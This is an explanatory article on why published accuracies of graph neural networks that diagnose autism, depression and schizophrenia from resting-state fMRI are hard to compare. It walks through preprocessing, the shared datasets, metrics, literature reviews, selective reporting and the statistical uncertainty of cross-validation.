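# Why reported accuracies of graph neural networks for psychiatric diagnosis from brain scans are hard to compare and trust

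## From a brain scan to a reported accuracy

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks slow changes in blood oxygen across the brain, an indirect sign of which areas are active. Since about 2017, researchers have trained graph neural networks (GNNs), neural networks that work on sets of linked points, to use these recordings to tell people with autism, depression or schizophrenia from people without a diagnosis. Published accuracies range from about 60%, not far above guessing, to almost 100%. The papers are hard to rank by accuracy because each figure depends on a long series of decisions, and few teams make the same ones.

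### How clinicians diagnose now

Clinicians diagnose all three conditions by talking to people, watching them, and comparing what they learn with the criteria in one of two manuals, the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) or the *International Classification of Diseases*. For autism, many also use two standard instruments: the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS), in which a trained examiner observes the person, and the Autism Diagnostic Interview-Revised (ADI-R), an interview with a parent or other caregiver. In research on depression and schizophrenia, the interviewer often follows a script such as the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM Disorders (SCID).

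Researchers want a scan-based test because they are dissatisfied with current psychiatric diagnosis. *A multi-site, multi-disorder resting-state magnetic resonance image database* (Tanaka, Yamashita and colleagues, 2021) reports that symptoms overlap between disorders and vary so much within them that the diagnostic categories are less valid. Clinicians also still have no objective marker to help them diagnose depression, according to *The DIRECT consortium and the REST-meta-MDD project* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022).

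The labels a network learns from are diagnoses that clinicians made by interview, so the best it can do in these studies is agree with the clinician. El Gazzar, Thomas and Van Wingen (2022), in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks for fMRI Analysis*, suggest that noise in the labels may limit the accuracy of every model. If so, a reported accuracy near 100% is suspicious. Clinics rarely use such models, as Chan, Girish and colleagues (2024) point out in *Discovering robust biomarkers of psychiatric disorders from resting-state functional MRI*. Many teams train them mainly to learn which brain connections differ in a disorder.

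### From the scanner to a graph

Most of this work uses resting-state fMRI, in which the participant lies in the scanner for a few minutes with no task. Instructions vary by site. ABIDE's *Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange I* page describes adults at Caltech who kept their eyes closed and stayed awake, children at the Kennedy Krieger Institute in Baltimore who looked at a crosshair, and participants at Carnegie Mellon University who lay in the dark and may have fallen asleep. The scanner takes an image of the whole brain about every two seconds, or about 180 images in six minutes. Even at a coarse resolution, each image consists of more than 10,000 small cubes called voxels, and each voxel yields one noisy signal over time.

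Preprocessing comes next. The steps that Di Martino, Yan and colleagues (2014), in *The Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange*, applied are fairly typical:

- They corrected for head movement and for the slightly different moments at which the scanner records each slice.
- They removed the part of the signal that six measures of head motion, five estimates of background noise and a steady drift could account for.
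- They kept only fluctuations between 0.009 and 0.1 cycles per second.
- They warped every brain onto a standard template and blurred the result a little.

Other teams order or tune these steps differently, or leave some out. The Preprocessed Connectomes Project released five versions of the same autism scans, each processed by a different team using its preferred tools.

An atlas, a fixed division of the brain into regions, then cuts the data down to size. The AAL atlas in its common form has 116 regions and the Craddock 200 atlas has 200. Averaging the voxels inside a region gives one time course per region, with less noise than any single voxel. The functional connectivity between two regions is the correlation between their time courses, nearly always Pearson's:

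$$r_{ij}=\frac{\sum_t (x_i(t)-\bar x_i)(x_j(t)-\bar x_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_i(t)-\bar x_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (x_j(t)-\bar x_j)^2}}$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the signal of region $i$ at time $t$ and $\bar x_i$ is its average over the scan. The correlation is 1 if the two signals rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. Computing it for every pair of regions produces a symmetric matrix. The matrix holds 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 distinct correlations for 200 regions and 6,670 for 116 regions.

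A team could now put the 19,900 numbers in a list and give them to a support vector machine, an older method that looks for a boundary between two groups. Simpler models like this serve as baselines for judging new ones. But with 19,900 numbers per person and only a few hundred people in the study, a model can memorise quirks of the people it trains on. The list also discards the information about which correlations share a region. Chan and colleagues give both points as reasons for using GNNs, which can use fewer adjustable parameters and keep the network structure.

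To build a graph, the team treats each region as a node and draws an edge between two nodes if their correlation is strong enough. El Gazzar and colleagues used proportional thresholding, which keeps a set share of the strongest connections. Keeping the top 10% of 19,900 connections would leave 1,990 edges. Some teams keep the strength of each edge, and others replace it with a 1. Nobody knows the brain's true network, so the edges can't be checked against it, and El Gazzar and colleagues call the choice "rather an arbitrary process".

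Each node also needs features, the numbers that describe it. These are usually the region's connection profile, which is its whole row of the correlation matrix, so each region in a 200-region atlas has 200 features. The profile usually includes the weak correlations, so thresholding removes their edges from the graph but leaves their values in the network's input.

### What the network does with the graph

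A GNN updates each node by combining its features with those of its neighbours, a step known as message passing. Chan and colleagues write the core of it as

$$X_i' = \alpha_{ii}X_iU+\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}\alpha_{ij}X_jW$$

where $X_i$ is the list of features of node $i$, $\mathcal N(i)$ the set of its neighbours, and $X_i'$ the updated features. The matrices $U$ and $W$ hold weights that the network learns in training. The coefficients $\alpha$ determine how much the node's own features count against those of each neighbour.

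A toy brain with three regions shows the arithmetic. Regions A and B correlate at 0.6, B and C at 0.5, and A and C at only 0.1. The threshold keeps the two stronger links, so B has two neighbours and A and C have one each. The connection profiles, in the order A, B, C, are:

- A: (1, 0.6, 0.1)
- B: (0.6, 1, 0.5)
- C: (0.1, 0.5, 1)

Suppose every region gives half the weight to itself and splits the other half equally among its neighbours. Suppose also that $U$ and $W$ are both the column (1, 0, −1), which boils a profile down to a single number, the correlation with A minus the correlation with C. That number is 0.9 for A, 0.1 for B and −0.9 for C. The update for B is then

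0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × (−0.9) = 0.05.

The same rule gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for A, and 0.5 × (−0.9) + 0.5 × 0.1 = −0.4 for C. Most networks then apply a simple non-linear function, often one that turns negative values into zero, which leaves 0.5 for A, 0.05 for B and 0 for C. A second round of message passing would let information from C reach A through B, although no edge joins A and C. El Gazzar and colleagues stopped at two rounds because they saw no gain from more.

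Pooling, also called readout, combines all the nodes into one description of the whole brain, for example by taking their mean, which here is (0.5 + 0.05 + 0) / 3, or about 0.183. A last layer turns this into a class score. With a weight of 4 and an offset of −1, it computes 4 × 0.183 − 1, or about −0.27, which the standard logistic function converts to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the cut-off for "patient" is 0.5, the network classifies this person as a control. A real network has many columns in $U$ and $W$ instead of one. It starts with random weights and adjusts them over many passes through the training data until its scores fit the known diagnoses better.

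Three types of GNN recur in this literature. A graph convolutional network (GCN) computes the coefficients $\alpha$ directly from the graph's edge strengths and the number of links each node has. A graph attention network (GAT) learns them by comparing the features of the two nodes, so that some neighbours count more than others. A graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds the neighbours' features to the node's own, which it can scale, and passes the sum through a small ordinary neural network.

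All of this concerns brain graphs, in which each graph represents one person's brain and the network classifies whole graphs. In a population graph, each node represents a person, edges link people with similar scans, ages, sex or scanning sites, and the network classifies nodes. This makes it easy to include personal data, but researchers have to decide what counts as similar. Chan and colleagues found brain graphs in 82.1% of the studies they reviewed and population graphs in 7.7%. Some teams combine the two.

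### The shared datasets

Most hospitals cannot scan a thousand patients, so research groups pool their scans. Five collections appear repeatedly in this research. Two come from the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE); *Enhancing studies of the connectome in autism* (Di Martino, O’Connor and colleagues, 2017) describes the second. REST-meta-MDD covers depression and comes from hospitals in China. SRPBS, named after Japan's Strategic Research Program for the Promotion of Brain Science, covers several disorders. The smallest, from the Center for Biomedical Research Excellence (COBRE) in New Mexico, covers schizophrenia.

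| Dataset | Patients | Controls | Sites | Basis of diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABIDE I | 539 (autism) | 573 | 17, United States and Europe | Clinical judgement, ADOS or ADI-R, or both |
| ABIDE II | 487 (autism) | 557 | 16, United States and Europe | Mostly as in ABIDE I; records and questionnaires in one collection |
| REST-meta-MDD | 1,300 (depression) | 1,128 | 17 hospitals with 25 cohorts, China | Clinical diagnosis |
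| SRPBS | 993 (several disorders) | 1,421 | 8, Japan | Mostly DSM criteria, with structured interviews at most sites |
| COBRE | 72 (schizophrenia) | 75 | 1, United States | SCID |

The ABIDE laboratories scanned people for their own purposes, without coordinating beforehand, and shared the results later. In ABIDE I, diagnoses in 13 of the 20 samples rest on clinical judgement together with the standard instruments, four on the instruments alone and three on judgement alone. The 2014 paper gives the number of autistic participants as 539 in its abstract and 533 in its results section. The 20 samples came from 17 sites, but some later work, such as *A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, counts them as 20 sites. That study also kept only 870 of the 1,112 participants, and papers differ widely in whom they keep.

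ABIDE II had 1,044 records in June 2016 but stayed open to new contributions, which probably explains why *Computer vision in autism spectrum disorder research* lists 1,114. A paper that reports using "ABIDE" may therefore have used any of several groups of people.

In REST-meta-MDD, each hospital ran the same preprocessing software on its own scans and shared the output along with age, sex, education and clinical details. This removes one source of variation, but teams working from the shared files cannot reprocess the raw images with a different pipeline. The consortium's own fMRI papers, listed by Chen and colleagues, used between 933 and 1,902 of the dataset's 2,428 people.

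The Japanese sites, by contrast, agreed on a recommended scanning protocol, though they used 14 scanners from three manufacturers. To measure how much the scanners affected the results, the consortium sent nine healthy men around the sites for repeated scans. Tanaka and colleagues report that differences between sites' scans, which researchers call site effects, came from both the machines and the kinds of people each site had recruited.

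COBRE avoids most of that problem. According to *Altered language–salience network connectivity in schizophrenia and differential associations with emotion regulation*, all participants were scanned on the same machine with the same protocol, and two psychiatrists independently confirmed each diagnosis. But the dataset is small, with 147 people in all.

### From predictions to a percentage

Suppose a team tests its trained network on 100 people, 30 of them patients, and gets this:

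| | Classified as patient | Classified as control |
|---|---|---|
| 30 patients | 15 | 15 |
| 70 controls | 7 | 63 |

Accuracy is the share of people the network classifies correctly, (15 + 63) / 100 = 78%. Sensitivity is the share of patients it classifies as patients, 15 / 30 = 50%. Specificity is the share of controls it classifies as controls, 63 / 70 = 90%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, 70%.

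The 78% is only eight percentage points above the accuracy of calling everybody a control, which would score 70%. That rule has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, whatever the sizes of the groups. In the part of REST-meta-MDD that El Gazzar and colleagues used, with 825 patients and 628 controls, calling everybody depressed would yield an accuracy of 56.8%. They report balanced accuracy but head the column "Acc.", so a reader could easily mistake their numbers for plain accuracies and compare them with those from other studies.

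Balanced accuracy also hides how a model's errors are split between patients and controls. On those depression data, their GCN correctly identified 57.6% of patients and 67.8% of controls, for a balanced accuracy of 62.6%. A support vector machine had a similar balanced accuracy, 61.9%, but it correctly identified 79.0% of patients and only 44.9% of controls, a difference that would matter to a clinic.

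A high balanced accuracy also doesn't prove that a model has learned anything about a disorder. Of the 125 autistic participants in SRPBS, 115 came from Showa University in Tokyo, which supplied only 110 of the 1,421 controls. A rule that ignored the brain and labelled only the people from Showa as autistic would have 92% sensitivity and 92% specificity on the pooled data. A network that isn't given the hospital's name can still detect traces of the scanner in the data.

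The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calculating it requires the individual scores, which a table like the one above doesn't include. If three patients score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three controls score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the patient has the higher score in seven of the nine possible patient-control pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. The AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, which makes it useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show how well a model would do at the cut-off a clinic would have to choose.

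Whatever the measure, the model must be tested on people it wasn't trained on, since a network can memorise its training examples. Because there are so few participants, most teams reuse them through cross-validation. In the five-part version, they divide the participants into five groups, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every group has been tested. The reported accuracy is usually the average over the five tests, often with a ± figure for how much they varied. With the 1,207 ABIDE participants that El Gazzar and colleagues selected, each test covers about 241 people. With COBRE, each test covers about 29, so one more or one fewer correct classification changes that test's accuracy by over three percentage points.

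A random split usually puts people from the same site in both the training and test groups, so the network isn't tested on scans from unfamiliar scanners. Researchers must also keep the test group out of every earlier decision. If information about it gets into training or the choice of settings, which is called data leakage, the accuracy can be too high.

### The choices behind one number

The options multiply quickly. Two atlases, the ten thresholds that El Gazzar and colleagues compared, three types of GNN and three ways of pooling already make 180 combinations, each with its own accuracy, and that is with everything else held fixed. Before it has a figure to report, a team has to settle:

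- which dataset to use, and whom to drop for age, sex, head movement or poor images (the 2014 ABIDE paper kept 763 males out of 1,112 participants for its own imaging analyses)
- which preprocessing steps to apply, and whether to adjust the data statistically for site
- which atlas to use
- how to measure connectivity, and whether to compute it over the whole scan or in short windows
- how many edges to keep, and whether to keep their strengths
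- what features to give each node
- whether to build brain graphs, a population graph or both
- which GNN to use, with how many layers and what kind of pooling
- how long to train and with what settings, and on whose data to choose them
- which baselines to run, and how much effort to spend tuning them
- how to split the participants, at random or by site, and how often to repeat the split with a different random start
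- which measure to report, and from which of all the runs.

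## What reviews of the published studies found

The review by Chan and colleagues is the most useful guide to this literature. It covers 65 studies that used GNNs and resting-state fMRI to recognise autism, depression, schizophrenia or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Its supplement lists the sample, atlas, type of graph, accuracy and one baseline for nearly every study. These individual entries give good reasons not to rely on the average accuracies, even though the averages look respectable.

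### The averages and what goes into them

On 9 October 2024 the team searched two research databases for work on graph networks and fMRI, and found 158 records in PubMed and 480 in Scopus. Three reviewers independently checked the full texts. They kept studies that classified at least one of the four disorders from resting-state fMRI and clearly named the brain regions or connections that mattered most to the model. They excluded papers that only showed an unlabelled map of the brain. The team's main aim was to find regions and connections that recur across studies, as these are candidate biomarkers, or measurable signs of a disorder.

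This last rule probably favours studies that report high accuracies. A team whose network does barely better than guessing has little reason to examine which connections the network used, so its paper is more likely to be excluded. How much this raises the averages is unknown.

| Disorder | Studies | Mean accuracy | Mean sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | 42 | 76.1% | 661 |
| Depression | 20 | 73.6% | 1,003 |
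| Schizophrenia | 11 | 85.4% | 403 |
| ADHD | 4 | 71.8% | 374 |

The counts add up to more than 65 because some papers cover several disorders or datasets. The mean accuracy across all the studies with more than 100 samples was 75.7%.

One research group has a large effect on these figures. Two papers by Gu and colleagues, published in 2024 and 2025, appear in the supplement with the same accuracies (99.8% for autism and 93.4% for depression) and the same baselines, so the review probably counted one set of results twice. The 40 autism accuracies in the supplement have a mean of 75.8%, slightly below the published mean, and a median of about 73%. Without the two Gu papers, the autism mean falls to 74.5% and the depression mean falls from 73.6% to 71.5%.

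Schizophrenia has the highest mean accuracy, and Chan and colleagues suggest that GNNs can distinguish these patients from controls and that the biomarkers may be more reliable than those for other disorders. The mean is weak evidence for this. In one entry based on the Japanese SRPBS data, Zheng and colleagues (2024) have 93% accuracy on 92 patients and 92 controls, where guessing would score 50%. In another, Wang and colleagues (2024) have 82.5% on 142 patients and 505 controls, where calling everybody a control would score 78%. The mean counts both results equally, although the first is 43 points above its baseline and the second is about four points above its own. Chan and colleagues recalculated the mean without the most unbalanced samples and got 84.8%, so imbalance explains little of the original mean. They had no similar way to correct for differences in how teams recruited, scanned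 and tested people.

When the reviewers plotted all the studies together, accuracy generally fell as samples grew, and they suspect that small datasets boosted some of the good results. Some of that decline could come from the mix of disorders, since the schizophrenia studies report the highest accuracies and tend to be small. The reviewers describe accuracy within each disorder as fairly steady across sample sizes, but their own autism entries look less steady. The 13 entries with more than 900 people average 72.4%, while the other 27 average 77.4%, or 75.6% without Gu's two entries.

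*Multimodal graph neural networks in healthcare* (Vaida and Huang, 2026) covers 85 studies that combine several kinds of data or several kinds of network. It describes their results without pooling them because reporting practices and metrics varied too widely. Its tables list 12 models for autism, depression and schizophrenia. Half of these have no AUC, and only two have an accuracy, an AUC and an F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of "patient" labels that are correct.

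Other reviews report accuracies less cautiously. Gkintoni, Panagioti and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging AI-Driven Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Early Detection and Social Function Prediction*, reviewed 146 studies of autism and reported accuracies of 85–99% in their abstract. Only three of the 40 autism accuracies in Chan's supplement reach 85%, and two of those are Gu's. Both reviews may describe their own papers correctly, because they cover different methods and Gkintoni and colleagues include many studies of electrical recordings from the scalp (EEG). But a reader who sees only the abstract gets a range that mixes results from different people, machines and tests.

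The pooled average of 76.1% summarizes the accuracies that authors publish. A pooled average estimates a single quantity only if the studies measured the same thing, as drug trials can when they share an outcome and a placebo. These studies share a diagnosis, but they don't all measure accuracy the same way, so a clinic can't use 76.1% to predict how often a GNN would be right about new patients, and a researcher can't use it as the benchmark for a new network.

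### One dataset name, 27 sample sizes

Results are hard to compare even among the many studies that use ABIDE. The supplement has 36 entries based on all or part of the first ABIDE collection, with 27 different sample sizes, from 92 people to 1,112. At least one of these sizes is a misprint, because an entry for 1,009 people lists groups that add up to 1,109. The teams also used atlases from at least six families, with 90 to 264 regions, and some used several at once.

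The table shows ten of the entries, named by first author and year. HO is the Harvard-Oxford atlas, which comes in slightly different versions. A ChebNet is an early relative of the GCN, and the other unfamiliar baselines are ordinary neural networks without message passing.

| Entry | Autism / controls | Atlas | Graph | New model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao 2022 | 45 / 47, New York University only | AAL, 116 regions | Brain | 79.9% | Fully connected network, 72.6% |
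| Shao 2021 | 403 / 468 | HO, 111 | Population | 79.5% | Multilayer perceptron, 78.1% |
| Zhang 2022 | 403 / 468 | HO, 112 | Both | 81.8% | Population GCN, 71.4% |
| Li 2022 | 403 / 468 | Several | Both | 86.3% | Population GCN, 69.5% |
| Gu 2025 | 403 / 468 | HO, 110 | Both | 99.8% | Population GCN, 96.8% |
| Hu 2021 | 505 / 530 | HO, 110 | Brain | 68.0% | ChebNet, 63.6% |
| Cui 2023 | 505 / 530 | Craddock, 200 | Both | 73.1% | Support vector machine, 64.0% |
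| Zheng 2024, CI-GNN | 528 / 536 | AAL, 116 | Brain | 71.0% | GAT, 68.0% |
| Zheng 2024, BPI-GNN | 528 / 536 | AAL, 116 | Brain | 71.0% | GAT, 68.0% |
| Zhu 2021 | 1,112 in all, groups unclear | AAL, 116 | Brain | 72.5% | Population GCN, 69.7% |

Every figure here is an accuracy, because Chan and colleagues could find that measure most often. El Gazzar and colleagues' ABIDE results are balanced accuracies, so they don't belong in the table. The supplement also leaves out how each team divided people into training and test groups, so two entries with the same people and atlas could still come from very different tests.

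The four entries with 403 autistic participants and 468 controls almost certainly use the same 871 people, whose preprocessed data are public and popular. Their accuracies still range from 79.5% to 99.8%, and the new architectures can't explain most of that difference. Zhang, Li and Gu all compared their networks with a GCN on a population graph, which scored 71.4% in Zhang's study, 69.5% in Li's and 96.8% in Gu's. Gu's baseline therefore scored higher than every new model the other teams built for these 871 people. Gu's new model improved on its baseline by only three points, while Zhang's improved by more than ten and Li's by almost 17. Most of Gu's lead must come from something else in the study, perhaps the features, the data split or leakage from the test group, but the supplement doesn't contain enough detail to tell which.

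The same thing happens with depression. Four entries use the same 282 patients and 251 controls from a single cohort of REST-meta-MDD, and their accuracies are 60.9%, 77.6% and, for both of Gu's papers, 93.4%. The first two used the same AAL atlas and compared their networks with a GCN. The GCN scored 55.7% in one paper, just above the 52.9% from labelling everyone depressed, and 75.5% in the other. The 20-point gap between the two GCNs is far larger than the gain either paper reports for its new model.

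Only the two rows by Zheng and colleagues in the table can reasonably be compared with each other. They have the same class counts, atlas and baseline score, and the new models, CI-GNN and BPI-GNN, both reach 71.0%. The group also tested the models on matching samples, where they scored 72% and 73% for depression and 93% and 91% for schizophrenia. The two architectures therefore perform about equally when the data and laboratory are the same.

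The next best comparison is between a new model and its baseline in the same paper, because the team usually tests both on the same people. Even that comparison is fair only if the team put similar effort into tuning both models.

### Biomarkers that don't recur

If many accurate networks relied on the same few brain connections, that would be some evidence that they were detecting the disorder. Chan and colleagues looked for such agreement and found very little. No individual connection recurred across the autism studies or across the depression studies. There was more agreement on brain regions, with the precuneus, thalamus, superior temporal gyrus, prefrontal cortex and cingulate cortex each appearing in more than three autism studies.

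Studies are much more likely to agree by chance on regions than on connections, though. If two studies using the 116-region AAL atlas each name ten regions at random, they will share 0.86 regions on average. If they each name ten of the 6,670 possible connections at random, they will share about 0.015 connections on average. With dozens of autism studies, some large regions are bound to come up repeatedly, so a connection that came up three times would be much more impressive than a region that did.

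The lack of recurring connections doesn't show that the accuracies are wrong. There are at least three ordinary reasons for it:

- Teams use different atlases, so a connection in one study may have no exact counterpart in another. AAL appeared in 58% of the studies, which helps, but AAL itself comes in versions with different numbers of regions.
- Reporting is thin. Only about a quarter of the results name connections at all, and some papers list the top 30 features while others mention a few in passing.
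- Many connections carry overlapping information, so two networks can classify equally well while relying on different ones.

Zheng's two networks, for example, had similar accuracies but yielded different biomarkers. On the same sample of 92 schizophrenia patients and 92 controls, their accuracies were 93% and 91%. The important connections were mainly those of the left hippocampus in one network, and those among frontal regions and around the insula in the other. The networks and the methods for finding important connections both differed, so it's unclear which caused the disagreement.

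When studies do not identify the same important connections, the reported accuracies lose a possible source of support. A network that had learned the quirks of its training sample, or of one hospital's scanner, would also identify connections that other studies did not find. Agreement between studies would not be conclusive either, since most of the autism studies use the same ABIDE scans and could all pick up the same flaw in them. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work in which the important features were biased towards the largest site in a pooled dataset.

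Only 6 of the 65 studies used an objective metric to test whether their biomarkers were stable. One such metric, fidelity, removes the features that supposedly matter most and measures how far the network's confidence drops. Another check trains the same network from a different random start and compares the two lists of biomarkers. Teams usually search older papers for matching brain regions instead, which is a weak test because the field has linked each disorder to a large part of the brain.

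### How reviewers rate the risk of bias

The broadest counts of weak methods come from Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling inequalities affect generalization of neuroimaging-based diagnostic classifiers in psychiatry*. (This is a different Chen from the one who described REST-meta-MDD.) They examined 476 studies, published from 1990 to July 2021, in which a model used brain imaging to tell psychiatric patients from controls. Nearly three quarters of the models used MRI and about a fifth used EEG. GNNs were new to the field when the search ended, so the counts mostly describe the habits that GNN researchers inherited:

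- 348 studies (73%) had fewer than 200 participants.
- 401 studies (84%) did not test the model on an independent sample.
- 114 studies (24%) reported balanced accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUC, which the reviewers treat as the minimum.
- 58 studies offered their trained model, and the reviewers could actually get hold of 19.
- 91 studies offered their data, and the reviewers could get hold of 14.

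The reviewers tried each link, and most did not work. Outsiders could obtain the trained model for 4% of the studies and the original data for 3%. For the rest, nobody outside the research team could rerun the published classifier to check its reported accuracy.

Chen and colleagues also compared average accuracies across these groups, giving more weight to more precise results. Models tested on an independent sample averaged 72.7%, and the others 77.8%. Models trained in one country and tested in another averaged 72.8%, compared with 82.7% for those trained and tested in the same country. These differences fit the idea that ordinary tests overstate a model's accuracy. But the averages come from different studies of different disorders, so they don't measure how much accuracy any one model would lose if tested elsewhere.

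They also found that the share of studies using deep learning or other complicated models rose from zero in 2012 to 32% in 2020, while average accuracy showed no clear trend between 2011 and 2020. Newer studies also tended to be larger and more careful, which could have hidden a real improvement. Still, the lack of a clear trend is a reason to doubt that a more elaborate network will bring a large gain.

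The reviewers then scored each study on five points: the sample, cross-validation, independent testing, reporting, and access to data and models. Scores rose over the years, and higher-scoring studies tended to report lower accuracies.

In the same paper, Chen and colleagues describe their earlier appraisal of 555 psychiatric imaging models using PROBAST, a standard checklist for studies that build prediction models. They rated 83.1% of the models as having a high risk of bias, and 398 had inadequate sample sizes. No study had properly examined calibration, which is whether, for example, 70 out of 100 people with a predicted risk of 70% are patients. A high rating means that the design could have distorted the result, not that it did, and two models with the same rating may be wrong by very different amounts.

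More recent reviews repeat these complaints. *Artificial intelligence support for diagnosis of neurodevelopmental disorders during childhood*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, counted how many of them named each problem. The most common was missing external validation (32 reviews), followed by a lack of standard methods (31), small or undiverse samples (26), and differences in methods and metrics (21). These counts of reviews that raised a problem are much weaker evidence than Chen's counts of studies that had it. Reviews of the same field often cover the same papers, so the 32 complaints may be based on far fewer separate studies than the number suggests.

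### Reporting the best result

Reviewers have counted how often code, data and metrics are missing. It is harder to find out how many results a team had before it chose one to publish, and none of these reviews counted the papers that report only their best run or best atlas. Evidence of this selective reporting has to come from individual papers and from patterns in the published figures.

*Characterizing Psychiatric Disorders Through Graph Neural Networks* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows how much accuracy can vary between runs of the same network. The team trained three types of GNN on 98 people with depression and 98 controls from the SRPBS dataset, matched for age, sex and site, and ran each network ten times. The best of the three, which discards less important brain regions as it goes, averaged 71.5%, but single runs ranged from 65.0% to 77.5%. The team held out a fifth of the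 participants, and these percentages are consistent with a group of 40, so the best and worst runs differ by five people. For schizophrenia the range was 69.6% to 80.4%, which is also a difference of five people.

Lee and colleagues published the mean, spread and range of their accuracy over ten runs, which is more than many papers do. If they had published only the best run for depression, their reported accuracy would have been six points higher, and readers would have had no way to tell. Their figures may still be too high, because they used the same held-out people to choose the network's settings and to measure its accuracy. The spread over ten runs doesn't reflect this problem or the uncertainty from testing so few people. A paper needs a confidence interval to show that uncertainty, and Chan's supplement has none.

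Test data can also influence choices made before training starts. Sunil, Gowtham and colleagues (2024), in *Graph neural network and machine learning analysis of functional neuroimaging*, studied 50 people with schizophrenia and 122 controls. To choose the threshold for edges, they compared several values on all 172 people, using three simpler models. No threshold was statistically better than the rest, but 0.2 looked most promising, so they used it in all later analyses. Data from the people later used to test the networks had therefore helped to determine how the graphs were built. The paper describes this comparison openly, but a paper that reported only the final threshold would look more reliable even if it had made the same comparison.

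Several entries in Chan's supplement list more than one brain atlas but only one accuracy. Some of those networks combine the atlases, which is legitimate, but a team could also have tried each atlas separately and reported only the best result. The supplement doesn't distinguish between these cases.

The clearest pattern is in the table's last two columns, where 73 entries across all four disorders give accuracies for both a new model and a baseline. The new model is more accurate in all 73, by 0.1 to 21.8 points. Some entries overlap, and a new architecture may well help in many cases. But the margin is often only two or three points, and with test groups this small, at least a few good models should do worse than the baseline by chance. El Gazzar and colleagues, who compared models without proposing a new one, found no advantage for GNNs over a simpler network. Such consistent wins suggest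 that teams tune their own models more thoroughly than the baselines, or that they don't publish designs that lose. Both probably happen, and it isn't possible to tell from the table which matters more.

The margins can also mislead. The supplement lists 82% for Sunil and colleagues' new network and 77% for a GCN. But in their paper they report that this difference is not statistically significant, that an ordinary decision tree reached 78.2%, and that their GNNs are "on par" with the simpler models. The narrowest win is in the entry with the largest sample, a depression study of 2,498 people by Gallo and colleagues (2023), whose GCN scored 61.3% and support vector machine 61.2%.

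Reviewers cannot count unpublished failures directly, so they look for indirect signs of them. If small studies are published only when their results are good, the small published studies will show better results than the large ones. *Optimizing Treatment Strategies in the Bipolar Disorder Spectrum With Classical AI Approaches*, a 2026 review of models for guiding treatment, describes this pattern, with nearly perfect AUCs in small studies and moderate ones in larger studies. However, the Egger test, which checks for a lopsided spread of results, showed no evidence of bias (P = 0.56). Small studies can also score higher because their patients are more alike or because their models memorise more, and the same explanations could apply to the falling accuracies in Chan's plot.

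## How much a small sample lets an accuracy vary by chance

Chan's supplement gives accuracies without confidence intervals. A reader can calculate a rough interval for most of them, because for a trained model the interval depends only on the accuracy and the number of people tested.

### The uncertainty from the test group

Suppose a trained network would correctly classify a share $p$ of all the people it might ever meet. Each test person counts as 1 if the network is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a count like this has a variance of $p(1-p)$. For $n$ independent people the variances add up to $np(1-p)$. The accuracy is the total divided by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$, so the standard error, the typical distance between the measured and the true accuracy, is

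$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of the time, the measured accuracy falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true one. For a network with a true accuracy of 75%:

| People tested | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 29 (a fifth of COBRE) | 8.0 points | ±15.8 points |
| 100 | 4.3 | ±8.5 |
| 241 (one test group in El Gazzar's ABIDE sample) | 2.8 | ±5.5 |
| 871 (the popular ABIDE subset) | 1.5 | ±2.9 |
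| 7,200 | 0.5 | ±1.0 |

New architectures often beat their baselines by one to three points. Measuring a single accuracy to within one point takes about 7,200 people, roughly three times as many as REST-meta-MDD contains. If two teams test their models on different people, chance error in both accuracies affects the difference between them. The margin of error for that difference is about ±4 points if each team tests 871 people and ±12 points if each tests 100.

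Balanced accuracy is usually less certain than plain accuracy when the groups are unequal, because the smaller group determines half of it. In the earlier example with 30 patients and 70 controls, the plain accuracy of 78% has an interval of ±8 points, and the balanced accuracy of 70% has an interval of almost ±10 points. The sensitivity of 50%, measured on only 30 patients, could be off by 18 points either way.

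The formula is unreliable near 100% accuracy, and at 100% it gives an error of zero. An exact calculation shows that a network with a true accuracy of 88% has about a 2.5% chance of classifying all 29 people in a COBRE test group correctly.

With 533 people, the interval is about ±4 points, so chance can't explain most of the 20-point gap between two teams' GCNs on the same depression cohort. The gap must come mostly from how the teams built, trained or tested their networks.

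### Why the spread across folds is not an error bar

Many papers report a ± figure from cross-validation. This figure is either the standard deviation of the accuracies across the test groups (folds) or the standard error, which is that standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of folds. The division is valid only if the folds are independent measurements.

They aren't. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets have eight of the ten parts in common, which is 89% of each. Each test group also belongs to the training set of every other fold. If the study happened to recruit patients who are unusually easy to recognise, all ten networks will do well, and the differences between folds will give no hint of it. Bengio and Grandvalet, in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, write the true variance of the average as

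$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{1}{n}\sigma^2+\frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega+\frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma$$

Here $m$ is the number of people in a fold, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error on one person, $\omega$ is the covariance between the errors on two people in the same fold, and $\gamma$ is the covariance between the errors on two people in different folds. The spread across folds reflects $\sigma^2$ and $\omega$. It does not reflect $\gamma$, which moves all the folds up or down together, so the usual error bar leaves $\gamma$ out. Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no formula can estimate the variance of the cross-validation average without bias for every kind of data, because each cross-validation produces only one average. Repeating the cross-validation with a new split doesn't help, since the people are the same. In Bengio and Grandvalet's simulations, the part of the variance due to $\gamma$ could be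 about as large as the part due to $\sigma^2$.

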